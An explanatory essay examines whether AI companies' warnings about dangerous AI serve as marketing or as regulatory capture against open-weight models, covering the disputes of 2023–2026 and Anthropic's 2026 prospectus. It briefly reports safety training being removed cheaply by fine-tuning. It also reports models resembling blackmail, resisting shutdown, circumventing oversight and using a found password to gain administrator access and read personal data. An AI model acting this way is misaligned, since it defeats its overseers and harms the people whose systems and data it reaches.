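# Are warnings about dangerous AI used to raise money and to restrict open models?

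## What is the accusation, and who makes it?

Since 2023, the heads of several AI companies, along with academic researchers and advocacy groups, have warned that advanced AI could help people make biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. Critics say these warnings attract investors and grants, and give governments a reason to restrict the AI models that anyone can download for free and that compete with the companies' own. These critics include a Turing Award winner, a White House adviser and some prominent Silicon Valley investors. The people they accuse have responded publicly several times.

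### Open-weight and closed models

An AI model such as a chatbot consists mostly of weights, a very large set of numbers that its developer sets by training it on data. Anyone can download the weights of an *open-weight model*, run them on their own hardware and change them. (People on both sides often say "open source", usually meaning the same thing.) The owner of a *closed model* keeps the weights private and lets customers use the model only through its own service. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable models at a given time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts advanced open-weight models only several months behind the closed frontier.

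Developers of both open and closed models add *safeguards* (refusals, filters and monitoring) to stop a model from helping with harmful requests. The owner of a closed model keeps control of them after release and can watch what customers ask, ban an abuser and fix a fault for everybody at once. Once a developer releases weights, copies sit on machines it has no access to, and, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) explains, nobody can monitor them centrally. The developer can publish a corrected version, but *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) notes that this works only if the people running the old one choose to switch. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) uses the phrase "no undo button" for this problem.

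Users can also remove the safeguards, usually by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further on new examples. Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). Many users lack the skill or incentive to do this, so the concern in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) is about highly motivated attackers.

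Closed models have a version of the same weakness. Many companies sell fine-tuning as a service, and Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's to compromise the safety training of GPT-3.5 Turbo with as few as ten examples, for less than 20 cents. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) concludes that limits on open weights would not fix the more basic vulnerability. That slightly overstates the case, because OpenAI can fix such a flaw or refuse a customer, while Meta cannot change or withdraw a downloaded copy of Llama. A competitor may also copy some of a closed model's ability through *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Openness also has safety benefits. As the *2026 Singapore Consensus* acknowledges, it spreads power more widely and makes models easier for researchers to study.

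### Dangerous-capability arguments

A *dangerous-capability argument* has two steps. The first is that an AI model can, or soon will, give serious help with mass harm, usually through biology or hacking. The second is that a company or a government should therefore adopt some policy, such as keeping weights private or requiring a licence. One can accept the first step and reject the second. In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration found that the evidence did not yet justify restrictions on open weights, and recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor them and act later, as *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* recounts.

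Much depends on *marginal risk*, the danger a model adds beyond what people could already do with search engines, textbooks and other tools. Researchers try to measure it with *uplift studies*, experiments that compare how well people do a risky task, or a stand-in for one, with and without an AI model. Outsiders often struggle to check the results because researchers withhold some details as an *information hazard*, true information whose publication could help someone do harm. Many warnings are also *worst-case arguments*, which rest on a very harmful outcome of low or unknown probability, so a few years without such an outcome cannot refute them. A real danger of this kind would involve this secrecy and uncertainty, but both would also help someone who was exaggerating.

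### Three accusations that people run together

Critics tend to make three accusations in one breath, and since each needs different evidence it helps to name them.

The *marketing charge* is that warnings sell products and shares. Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the research team Google Brain, gave the reasoning in The Batch's *The Psychology of AI Doom*: if a technology can destroy the world, "it has to be worth a lot". If the charge were true, we would expect warnings to cluster around product launches and funding rounds and to focus on the company's own newest model. We would also expect investors or customers to treat the danger as a reason to buy, outside testers to tend to find the product less dangerous than its maker said, and companies to stay silent when a warning would reduce their sales.

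The *capture charge* is that companies use warnings to win rules that burden open rivals. If it is true, we would expect these companies to have proposed duties that the owner of a closed model can meet and the publisher of open weights cannot, such as monitoring every user or recalling a faulty model. We would also expect them to resist rules that burden closed models just as much, and other large closed developers to join in, since they would share the benefit. If the rules pass, fewer open models should appear.

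The *funding charge* is that donors who have already decided that AI is dangerous pay for research that supports that conclusion. It is aimed more at researchers and advocacy groups than at companies. The fact that worried donors fund worried researchers is not evidence for the charge, because they would do so even if both were right. Better evidence would be that studies with such funding find more danger than other studies of the same question, that their designs leave out the comparison with a search engine, or that researchers who find no danger fail to publish or lose their grants.

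Any of these could be true without the others. A company can also profit from a warning that happens to be correct.

### Regulatory capture

The charge of *regulatory capture* comes from economics. It means that firms have shaped the rules that govern them, so that the rules serve the firms and not the public. Scholars usually trace the idea to a 1971 article by the Chicago economist George Stigler. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that he never used the phrase there and that others had described the phenomenon before him.

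Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries generally acquire the regulation they live under, and that it works mainly to their advantage. He listed four things an industry can want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, action against substitutes for its product, and help in fixing prices. Cash is less attractive than it looks because new firms will enter and claim a share, whereas a barrier to entry keeps the gains with existing firms. His example of action against substitutes was butter producers who wish to suppress margarine. The theory appeals to critics of the AI companies because a licence to train large models would control entry, and free open-weight models are substitutes for closed ones.

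Stigler tested the idea on trucks. In the early 1930s every American state regulated their size and weight, and railways, which were losing short-haul freight to trucks, had reason to want tight limits. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where roads were good, and where rail hauls were long, so that trucks competed less with trains. Together these factors accounted for about half of the variation in limits on four-wheel trucks. But Carrigan and Coglianese relay the objection that states with long rail hauls may have been less densely populated, so heavy trucks endangered fewer people there. The looser limits would then be consistent with legislators protecting the public.

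A rule can also serve both the public and the company that asked for it. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's example, the American requirement that drug makers prove a new drug safe and effective. Large firms can bear the cost far better than small ones, even if the requirement does good on balance. The accusation therefore needs evidence that concern for the public would not also explain, such as a heavy burden on open models that does little to reduce danger. Showing that a rule would favour the company that asked for it is not enough.

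### Bootleggers and Baptists

Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, added a political explanation in 1983. While reviewing proposed regulations in the 1970s, he had been surprised to find that industry representatives did not always oppose costly rules and sometimes feared he would succeed in getting rid of them. He explained this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* using the example of laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for the laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers supported them because they shut down legal competitors for the day. Lee observes in *Bootleggers, Baptists, Anger, and Voters* that the bootleggers' financial interest might not have been enough to get a ban through a legislature, so they needed the Baptists. Yandle's explanation holds even if the Baptists were sincere and right about drink.

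Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), applied this to AI in June 2023. In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) wrote that the Baptists are people who sincerely believe that AI threatens humanity, and the bootleggers are chief executives who would earn more if regulation created a cartel of approved vendors, protected from competition by start-ups and open source. He argued that the bootleggers usually win, citing the Dodd-Frank banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest American banks grew bigger.

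Andreessen then argued that some of the Baptists are probably bootleggers too, namely anyone who receives a salary or grants to "foster AI panic." This is the funding charge, and it stretches the metaphor. Yandle's bootleggers profited from the law, whereas a researcher on a grant profits from worry about AI, whether or not any law passes. Andreessen also offered little evidence for the charge. The writer Alan Jacobs, annotating the essay, followed one of its links and found a project by researchers already working at Stanford, who had reported many benefits of AI alongside some concerns. Andreessen did concede that attacking people's motives is not enough and that their arguments deserve to be considered on their merits.

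### LeCun, Ng and Hassabis, October 2023

The dispute intensified in the weeks before the British government's AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, told the Financial Times that regulating AI research too early would entrench the big companies. According to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*, he blamed the calls for regulation on a "superiority complex" among firms that trusted only themselves to build AI.

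On Sunday 29 October he wrote on X that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic were "doing massive corporate lobbying". He accused them of attempting "a regulatory capture of the AI industry", as quoted in Tangermann's *Godfather of AI Warns That Powerful Companies Are Seizing Control of It*. If they succeeded, he expected regulation to end open-source AI and leave a few companies from the American West Coast and China in control.

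Ng made a similar charge that week in the Australian Financial Review, tying it to government licensing of AI. SiliconANGLE's *Google Brain founder Andrew Ng says threat of AI causing human extinction* (2023) quotes his explanation that some large technology companies "would rather not have to try to compete with open source" and so were creating fear of extinction. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, replied that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the threat. His case shows that some of the people warning had no employer to protect, but it does not clear the companies, because businesses that seek rules for profit do best when sincere people support the same rules. Elon Musk, addressing what any rules should target, wrote that the risk lay in supercomputer clusters costing billions of dollars and not in "some startup in a garage".

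Hassabis answered LeCun on 31 October in a CNBC interview, which NBC Chicago carried under the title *Google DeepMind boss hits back at Meta AI chief over 'fearmongering' claim*. He disagreed with most of LeCun's comments and denied that DeepMind was seeking regulatory capture. He described three kinds of risk: near-term harms such as misinformation and bias, misuse by bad actors, and the long-term problem of keeping very advanced AI under control. He wanted to start discussing rules well before the worst of these arrived, but he left open which rules DeepMind favoured and how they would affect open models.

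The two sides were partly arguing about different risks. LeCun and Ng directed most of their scorn at the idea that AI might wipe out humanity, which LeCun called "preposterous". The case against open weights depends much more on misuse, where, as Hassabis said, the question is who has access to a system. Someone could agree with LeCun about extinction and still not want anyone to be able to download a model that is good at virology.

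Ng later became more guarded about motives. In his letter in The Batch, he still accused companies of pushing governments to burden open-weight competitors, but he said any specific person's motives were hard to guess and that he preferred to argue about a policy's effects.

### Sacks and Anthropic, October 2025

Two years later the accusation came from the White House. On 14 October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's "AI czar", wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering* (Pietsch, 2025) reported that he also blamed the company for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting start-ups.

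Sacks was responding to Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who had just published a speech. In *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, Clark (2025) called AI "a real and mysterious creature" and said he was deeply afraid. He asked for disclosure, saying the public should force AI companies to share economic data, monitor for harm to children and publish details about systems that pursue the wrong goals. The speech does not mention open-weight models. A suspicious reader could still point to Clark's remark that a public crisis gives policymakers "air cover for more ambitious things", and to his prediction elsewhere in the same newsletter that some entity would have to build and control the biggest AI model in the world to screen orders for synthetic DNA.

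The dispute was over Senate Bill 53, a California law that requires transparency from AI developers and protects whistleblowers. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support it publicly. After the law passed, OpenAI said it could "live with it". According to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*, Clark found the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic had backed a state law only because Congress had made no progress on a national one. He argued for simple rules with thresholds to protect start-ups, and compared the rules to the labels on food and medicine.

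A week after Sacks's post, Amodei (2025) replied in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*. He wrote that SB 53 exempts companies with annual revenue below $500 million, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption. He also wrote that tens of thousands of start-ups were Anthropic's customers, so damaging them "makes no sense for us".

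This is a good answer to the complaint that SB 53 hurts start-ups. It is a weaker answer to the charge of regulatory capture against open models, because the exemption does nothing for a company the size of Meta. A captured regulation can also favour small firms. The oil import quotas that Stigler discussed raised the cost of petroleum to Americans by $5 billion a year or more, and they gave the smallest refiners quotas equal to 11.4 percent of their daily input and the largest 3.8 percent. Anthropic's best defence is that a developer can publish its safety protocols, as the law requires, and still publish its weights. Anthropic's lone support for the law is also some evidence against the charge, since a law that sheltered closed developers from open ones should have attracted OpenAI and Google too.

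Nolan (2025), in *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, recorded how others soon joined in. Reid Hoffman, whose firm Greylock had invested in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys", while Musk, whose company xAI competes with Anthropic, endorsed Sacks. Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, attacked an "AI safety industrial complex". He thereby shifted the accusation from the company to the advocacy groups around it.

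Sacks repeated the charge of regulatory capture in August 2026, after he had left the government. Open weights had also become a subject of dispute that year. Kahn (2026) described the exchange in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*. The investor Gavin Baker complained that Amodei's warnings had fed public hostility to AI and opposition to data centres. That complaint fits poorly with the charge that the warnings are marketing, although a warning could hurt the industry and still help one firm in it. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier companies and favour smaller ones, and that he wanted rules that "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their specific risks. Sacks objected to any regulatory agency, arguing that new models would queue for approval while China went ahead. He summarized the disagreement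 by saying that Amodei thinks frontier AI is too powerful to distribute, while his own side thinks it is "too powerful to centralize".

### The accusers' own interests

LeCun worked for a company that gave its Llama models away and stood to lose from limits on doing so. Andreessen and Sacks both come from venture capital. Andreessen's firm, a16z, presents its political programme in *The Precautionary Empire* as a defence of start-ups against incumbents. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* lists Anthropic and OpenAI as favouring closed frontier models, and Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face, a site that hosts downloadable models, as favouring open ones. Nvidia sells chips to people who run either kind. Ng is an academic who also has his own businesses, and he calls himself "strongly pro open source".

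The charge also appeals to people who distrust large AI companies in general. Tangermann, a journalist at Futurism, thought LeCun's post was relevant because the AI business was becoming concentrated in fewer companies, a complaint that also applies to LeCun's employer.

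## What do AI companies gain from talk of danger?

Executives usually play down the risks of what they sell. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) gives the tobacco and energy industries as examples. Anyone who claims that AI companies' warnings are marketing has to explain why these companies would profit from playing up the risks. Critics have a fairly detailed explanation, and Anthropic's sale of shares to the public in November 2026 gave them more to cite.

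### How fear could sell

In the Los Angeles Times' *Afraid of AI?* (March 2023), Brian Merchant, then a technology columnist, argued that AI executives kept warning about their own product because they were selling "the fearsome power that your service promises", so they had no need to worry about scaring customers away. Sam Altman had just said that he was "a little bit scared" of the technology OpenAI was building, and Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, had said that such models would one day make it quite easy to cause a great deal of harm.

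When a company says that its model could soon help someone build a weapon or bring down a computer network, people infer that it could also handle invoices, contracts and customer complaints. Managers who believe this worry that their competitors will buy the model first, so they buy it themselves. Investors who expect many managers to do this raise their revenue forecasts and pay more for the company's shares. A warning may even be more persuasive than a boast, because it seems to go against the company's interest.

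Merchant supported his claim about managers with the historian David Noble's finding that fear of missing out drove much of the factory automation of the 1970s and 1980s, whether or not the machines turned out to be useful. Merchant thought OpenAI's future depended more on contracts with large companies than on $20 subscriptions, so the fears of managers mattered most. Tech Policy Press' *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* reports that many investors tell founders to describe their product as ambitiously as they can.

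A model's danger as a weapon is weaker evidence than it seems that the model can do routine office work, because it can be very good at finding flaws in software and still make mistakes with a payroll. Merchant also mixed fears of catastrophe with fears about jobs. Some of his best evidence was about jobs, such as a paper by OpenAI and University of Pennsylvania researchers estimating that about 19 percent of jobs would have at least half their tasks exposed to language models. That estimate plausibly helps to sell automation, but a manager can buy automation for fear of losing to a competitor without believing that AI could help cause a pandemic.

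Danger also lowers a company's value, since regulators may delay its products and victims may sue. Suppose investors think an AI company will be worth $2 trillion if its models can do most office work, and nothing otherwise. If they put the chance of success at 40 percent, the company is worth $800 billion. A frightening warning might raise their estimate to 45 percent, and the company's value to $900 billion. But if it also persuaded them that there was a 20 percent chance of regulators or courts wiping out that value, the company would be worth only $720 billion. With these invented numbers, the warning raises the company's value only if investors put that risk below about 11 percent.

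### Criti-hype

Critics of AI warnings often use the word *criti-hype*, which Lee Vinsel, a professor of science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, coined in a 2021 essay. It means criticism that repeats a product's sales claims but calls the effects bad instead of good. If a company says its chatbot will replace lawyers and a critic replies that this will ruin lawyers, both have assumed that the chatbot can do the work. Yann LeCun, who recommended the essay in February 2023, described criti-hype as work that magnifies a technology's "imagined dangers" while feeding on the hype of its advocates (LeCun, 2023).

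A critic can produce criti-hype without gaining from it or even noticing. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All*, which introduces an interview with Vinsel, comes closer to the charge that warnings are marketing when it says that people predict ruin "when they're selling something". That stretches the term, because the critic is now also the seller. The complaint also works only if the sales claim is false. If a model really can find and exploit flaws in software, someone who warns that it can is describing the product accurately.

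Pedersen (2024) studied hype and the spread of ChatGPT together in *Generative AI Adoption in Postsecondary Education, AI Hype, and ChatGPT's Launch*. Pedersen treated hype as a mixture of awe and dread and searched for it in The Economist and the Canadian newspaper The Globe and Mail. Of 55 articles that touched on education, 27 described overwhelming capabilities and 19 expressed vulnerability, fear or existential risk. Pedersen concludes that hype "got people to adopt generative AI", but counted themes in articles and did not ask anyone why they had signed up. ChatGPT also gained a million users within days of its launch, according to Pedersen, before most of that coverage could have appeared.

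### The warnings of autumn 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, resigned and wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". That month Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that in six months to a year AI might be able to direct a swarm of agents powerful enough to take over the whole internet. He and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, both said that the most advanced American models were dangerous and needed regulation and independent testing before release. Both companies were then preparing to sell shares to the public.

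Garance Burke of the Associated Press (AP) wrote that the companies stood to gain political influence before the midterm elections and money from the coming share sales (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, ABC News, 27 September 2026). Experts, analysts and former government evaluators told the AP that the companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules. According to the story, the companies saw Coxon's resignation as a chance to present themselves as cautious market leaders just when they needed new capital.

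*Anthropic and OpenAI seek to shape how AI's controlled* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026) quotes Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the financial data firm PitchBook, who thought the calls for caution were meant to please investors. In his view, the big companies could draw money and computing deals away from smaller competitors by looking like the safest bet, building "a wall or a moat" and "using the safety as the reason".

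Rolfes's theory differs from Merchant's. Merchant thinks customers want the most powerful product available and take danger as proof of power, so a company gains by making its own model sound as frightening as possible. According to Rolfes, danger makes a careful company more valuable because investors want the company least likely to cause a disaster. A company would then gain by saying that AI in general is frightening and that its own safeguards are good, and an accident with its own model would hurt it. Rolfes's theory fits the autumn of 2026 better, since both companies combined their warnings with praise for their own precautions.

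An Anthropic spokesperson told the AP that the company had been calling for regulation for several years. That is a fair reply to the charge that Anthropic invented its alarm for the share sale, but a warning it has repeated for years can still be useful to it. Liz Bourgeois of OpenAI pointed out to the AP that her company had recently paused training of its most advanced models. She added that the public wants assurance about safety, which "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves". A critic like Rolfes would hear a sales pitch in that, but a sincere company would also say it.

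President Trump took the suspicion further and called talk of risks to humanity a "HOAX" designed to help China. If such talk did help China, the American companies were hurting themselves by warning of danger.

### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic published its prospectus, the document describing the company to potential shareholders, on 26 October 2026. Any company selling shares on Wall Street must disclose the risks to investors, and most list risks such as competition and lawsuits. Anthropic's list was unusually long. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counts 93 pages of risks out of 335, compared with 38 out of more than 250 in the prospectus of SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket and AI company. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) puts the section's length at 69,800 words, compared with 15,600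 for Meta.

Its content was also unusual. Anthropic told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The company reported that models, including its own, had behaved in ways resembling blackmail, had tried to resist being shut down, and were getting better at circumventing oversight. Four of its models had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, then changed settings and read someone's personal information. Anthropic said it had found no evidence that the models were pursuing goals beyond the tasks it had set them.

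Most arguments about dangerous capabilities concern misuse. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that attackers had already used AI to find vulnerabilities and write malware, and that misuse in biology "could result in even greater harm". Anthropic added that the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

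Both sides can use this document. It presents catastrophe as something that could cost shareholders money, through accidents, regulation and damage to the company's reputation, rather than as a selling point. Anthropic could also face legal trouble if it misled investors, so its executives had more reason to be careful here than in an essay or an interview. But lawyers have good reason to put too much into a risk section, because investors may sue over an omission and rarely sue over excessive warnings. A company whose chief executive talks about catastrophe in public could hardly leave it out, whatever its executives privately believed.

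Elsewhere in the prospectus, the danger does help sell the company. In a letter to prospective shareholders, the founders wrote that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world realize AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. By Ortutay's account, Anthropic presents the share sale itself as a step towards reducing the risks. This is close to Rolfes's theory, because a buyer who accepts the founders' reasoning can see buying shares as a contribution to safety.

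Amodei's remarks on the first day of trading came closer to Merchant's. Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, quotes him comparing recent progress to a car that used to go 60 miles an hour and could now go 200. Amodei said Anthropic had in effect chosen to drive at 90 while it worked out how to go faster safely. An investor could come away both reassured by the company's caution and impressed by its technology.

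Some business journalists saw the danger as a liability. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) included a mock risk section for the two companies and called "we might cause the end of civilization" a "doozy of a risk factor". The joke depends on readers expecting such a sentence to put investors off.

### Did the warnings bring in money?

Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026) reported that Anthropic had raised $65 billion in late May at a valuation of $965 billion. In November it raised another $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a first sale of shares, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*. Huamani puts Anthropic's value at $1.75 trillion after the first day of trading. The company's value rose by more than three quarters in less than six months, a period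 that included the autumn warnings.

The timing of the warnings is weak evidence that they are marketing, because Anthropic was raising money or preparing to for most of the year. It had a funding round in May and a share sale in November, so a critic could have pointed to a nearby deal whatever month it chose for a warning. Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its prospectus, which means the share sale was under way three months before Coxon resigned. The company also did not choose the date of that resignation, which set off much of the discussion.

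The first day of trading is just as hard to interpret, because it could be used to argue either that fear had helped the shares or that it had hurt them. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, reports that the shares rose even though American share indexes had fallen to seven-month lows. Tangermann (2026), in *Anthropic Stock Sputters After Historic IPO*, stresses that investors had once expected a value of $2 trillion, and mentions a scandal at the chip maker Nvidia, worries about debt and the election of politicians who oppose data centres.

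Investors' accounts of what they are paying for are more useful evidence. In June, before the AP interviewed him, Rolfes (2026) published *Anthropic*, a long note on whether the company was worth $965 billion. He scored it on revenue quality, capital efficiency, access to computing power, governance and the durability of its lead over competitors. None of these criteria concerns how dangerous its models are. Rolfes located Anthropic's "moat" in Claude Code, a programming tool built so deeply into customers' work that switching would be costly. That part of the note doesn't mention safety, which he gave three months later as the reason for the barrier around the industry. Both explanations could be true, but he gave figures only for the one based on Claude Code.

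His note also allows a rough test. If warnings inflate what investors will pay, the company that warns most should have a high price relative to its sales.

| Company | Valuation | Estimated annual revenue | Valuation divided by revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | $965 billion | $47 billion | 20.5 |
| Databricks | $134 billion | $5.4 billion | 24.8 |
| OpenAI | $852 billion | $25–33 billion | 26–34 |
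| xAI | $250 billion | $3.2 billion | 78.1 |
| SSI | $32 billion | none | – |

These are Rolfes's figures from the start of June 2026, with revenue at its latest annual rate. Anthropic, one of the companies that warns most about catastrophe, had the lowest ratio of valuation to revenue of the four companies with any revenue. Its ratio was lower than that of Databricks, which sells data software, even though Anthropic's revenue had grown from $1 billion to $47 billion in about eighteen months and fast growth normally raises the ratio. The comparison is crude, since xAI's figure comes from its merger with SpaceX and investors had many other reasons to prefer one company to another. Sutskever's new company, SSI (Safe Superintelligence), is evidence in the other direction, because investors valued it at $32 billion with no revenue. They may have been paying for his record as a scientist, but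 they were certainly betting on a very powerful and possibly dangerous technology.

A low ratio does not rule out Merchant's mechanism, because fear might have raised the revenue itself. Spending by existing customers is some evidence against that. Rolfes estimated that they were paying 40 percent more than a year earlier, though he cautioned that sales through Amazon and Google, which are also large investors in Anthropic, might inflate the figure. More than 1,000 customers were each paying over $1 million a year, twice as many as two months earlier. Fear may have led some companies to buy a first subscription, but after a year of use they know what the software does, so its usefulness is a better explanation for the increased spending.

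Swoboda and colleagues examined the same question for the boom of 2023, when funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold to $25.2 billion. They found no evidence that talk of existential risk had caused the increase. They thought it simpler to suppose that ChatGPT had both attracted investors and made people worry about where the technology was heading. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so this paper too comes from an interested party. Its explanation is still a good one, and it would also account for 2026, since more capable models both attract money and frighten people.

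Anthropic's shares have had a daily market price since November, which makes a better test possible. An economist could compare days when the company issued only a warning with days when it released a product. If the claim that warnings are marketing is right, the shares should tend to rise on the warning days, after adjusting for the rest of the market. While the company was private, its price changed mainly at funding rounds, when much else had changed too.

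### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harms?

A company might also gain from talk of catastrophe if the talk draws attention away from harms the company is already causing. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, made this argument in the AP investigation. She said discussion had returned to existential risk "while deprioritizing a number of other safety-critical risks that exist today", and pointed out that militaries already use AI to kill people. In her view, Silicon Valley is more comfortable with unproven threats than with subjects such as surveillance, warfare, hacking incidents and the environmental effects of data centres.

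Before 2026, Merchant had already written that fear of an all-powerful AI obscured nearer problems such as discriminatory results, misinformation and the loss of artists' income. Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from several such statements. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy discussions while they argue for self-regulation, allows companies to turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws about future AI. Its second premise is that these effects distract people from the harms of today.

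Apart from investment, they doubt that the talk is responsible for much of this. They argue that executives dominate policy discussions in many industries because they have money and power. Companies also respond to present harms when their brand is at stake. In 2024 Google took an image generator offline after it produced historically inaccurate pictures, which its chief executive called "unacceptable". Politicians respond to present harms too. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill about catastrophic risk that year and signed several about deepfakes. Even where the four effects exist, attention to one danger need not come at the expense of another, because a rule that deals with today's harms may also reduce later ones. The paper does allow for some trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might spend money on cleaning training data, which would do little to prevent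 extinction.

This is a good reply to the claim that AI's critics have forgotten about present harms. Shoker's complaint is narrower: it is about which subjects the companies chose to raise in September 2026, and Californian laws from 2024 aren't evidence about that choice. However, Anthropic's record fits her theory badly. The company had been in open conflict with the Pentagon since February, after refusing to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Both are subjects that Shoker accuses the industry of avoiding.

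In a 2025 PNAS paper, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether warnings of AI catastrophe distract people from AI's present harms. In three online survey experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasized its benefits. The catastrophe headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe but no less concerned about immediate harms, which worried them much more in any case. This result goes against the simplest form of the distraction argument, which predicts that concern about present harms will fall. But reading headlines in a survey is weak exposure compared with months of news coverage. The experiments also measured only worry, and did not test whether warnings of catastrophe displace other bills in a legislature with limited time.

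### Does the public believe the warnings?

American polls from autumn 2026 suggest that most people believe the warnings. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) describes a Politico poll in which most Americans accepted AI leaders' warnings that the technology could destroy humanity. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 percent were concerned about a threat to human survival. But people worried much more about humans using AI to harm others, which fits Hoes and Gilardi's finding that fear of catastrophe does not displace more ordinary fears.

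Belief in the danger has not made people like AI companies. In August, Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that Americans disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers. Many Americans still used AI regularly, including for questions about health and household budgets. So fear and use of AI can coexist, as Merchant's theory requires, but a survey like this cannot show whether anyone uses AI because they fear it.

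The AP's experts suspected that the companies hoped their warnings would win them public favour. If so, the warnings seem to have worked poorly. AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026), published in October, reported that 64 percent thought development was going too fast, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow it down without stopping it. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards for AI companies. Swoboda and colleagues had predicted something like this. They called it risky for a company to talk up future dangers to avoid scrutiny, since a frightened public would probably demand more regulation. That would be less of a problem for a company that wanted regulation anyway, whatever its reasons.

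## Were models called too dangerous to release in fact dangerous?

One way to check warnings about dangerous AI is to look at models that companies held back because people might misuse them. OpenAI did this in February 2019 with GPT-2, which wrote plausible news stories. Anthropic did it in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which found and exploited software flaws. Critics called both decisions publicity stunts.

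### OpenAI and GPT-2

GPT-2 was a language model that could write several fairly coherent paragraphs in many styles. OpenAI announced it in February 2019 but published only the smallest of its four versions. It feared that people would use the larger ones to generate fake news, impersonate others in emails and automate abuse on social media. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

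OpenAI then released the other versions in order of size over nine months. The February version had 124 million parameters (roughly, weights). OpenAI followed it with versions of 355 million in May, 774 million in August and the full 1.5 billion in November. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) explained that larger models tend to write more reliably, so OpenAI could study how people used one size before deciding about the next. OpenAI also hoped that the public would meanwhile become more suspicious of what they read.

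VentureBeat reported that François Chollet, who created the deep learning library Keras, was among those who called OpenAI's decision to withhold the model a fear-mongering publicity stunt. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine learning researchers agreed with him, while people who worked on AI policy mostly welcomed the decision. Anima Anandkumar, then a research director at Nvidia, argued that withholding the model would hurt students and academics with few resources and do little to stop malicious people, who could rebuild it from what OpenAI had already published.

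In February 2019 OpenAI was a nonprofit with no product to sell, so marketing is an odd charge to make against it. But it set up a for-profit company in March and took $1 billion from Microsoft in July, so the attention may well have been useful.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, was more sympathetic. In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019), he granted that the model contained no real algorithmic advance, but every layperson he had spoken to was amazed by it. He also thought that showing that something is possible is often the hardest step in developing a technology.

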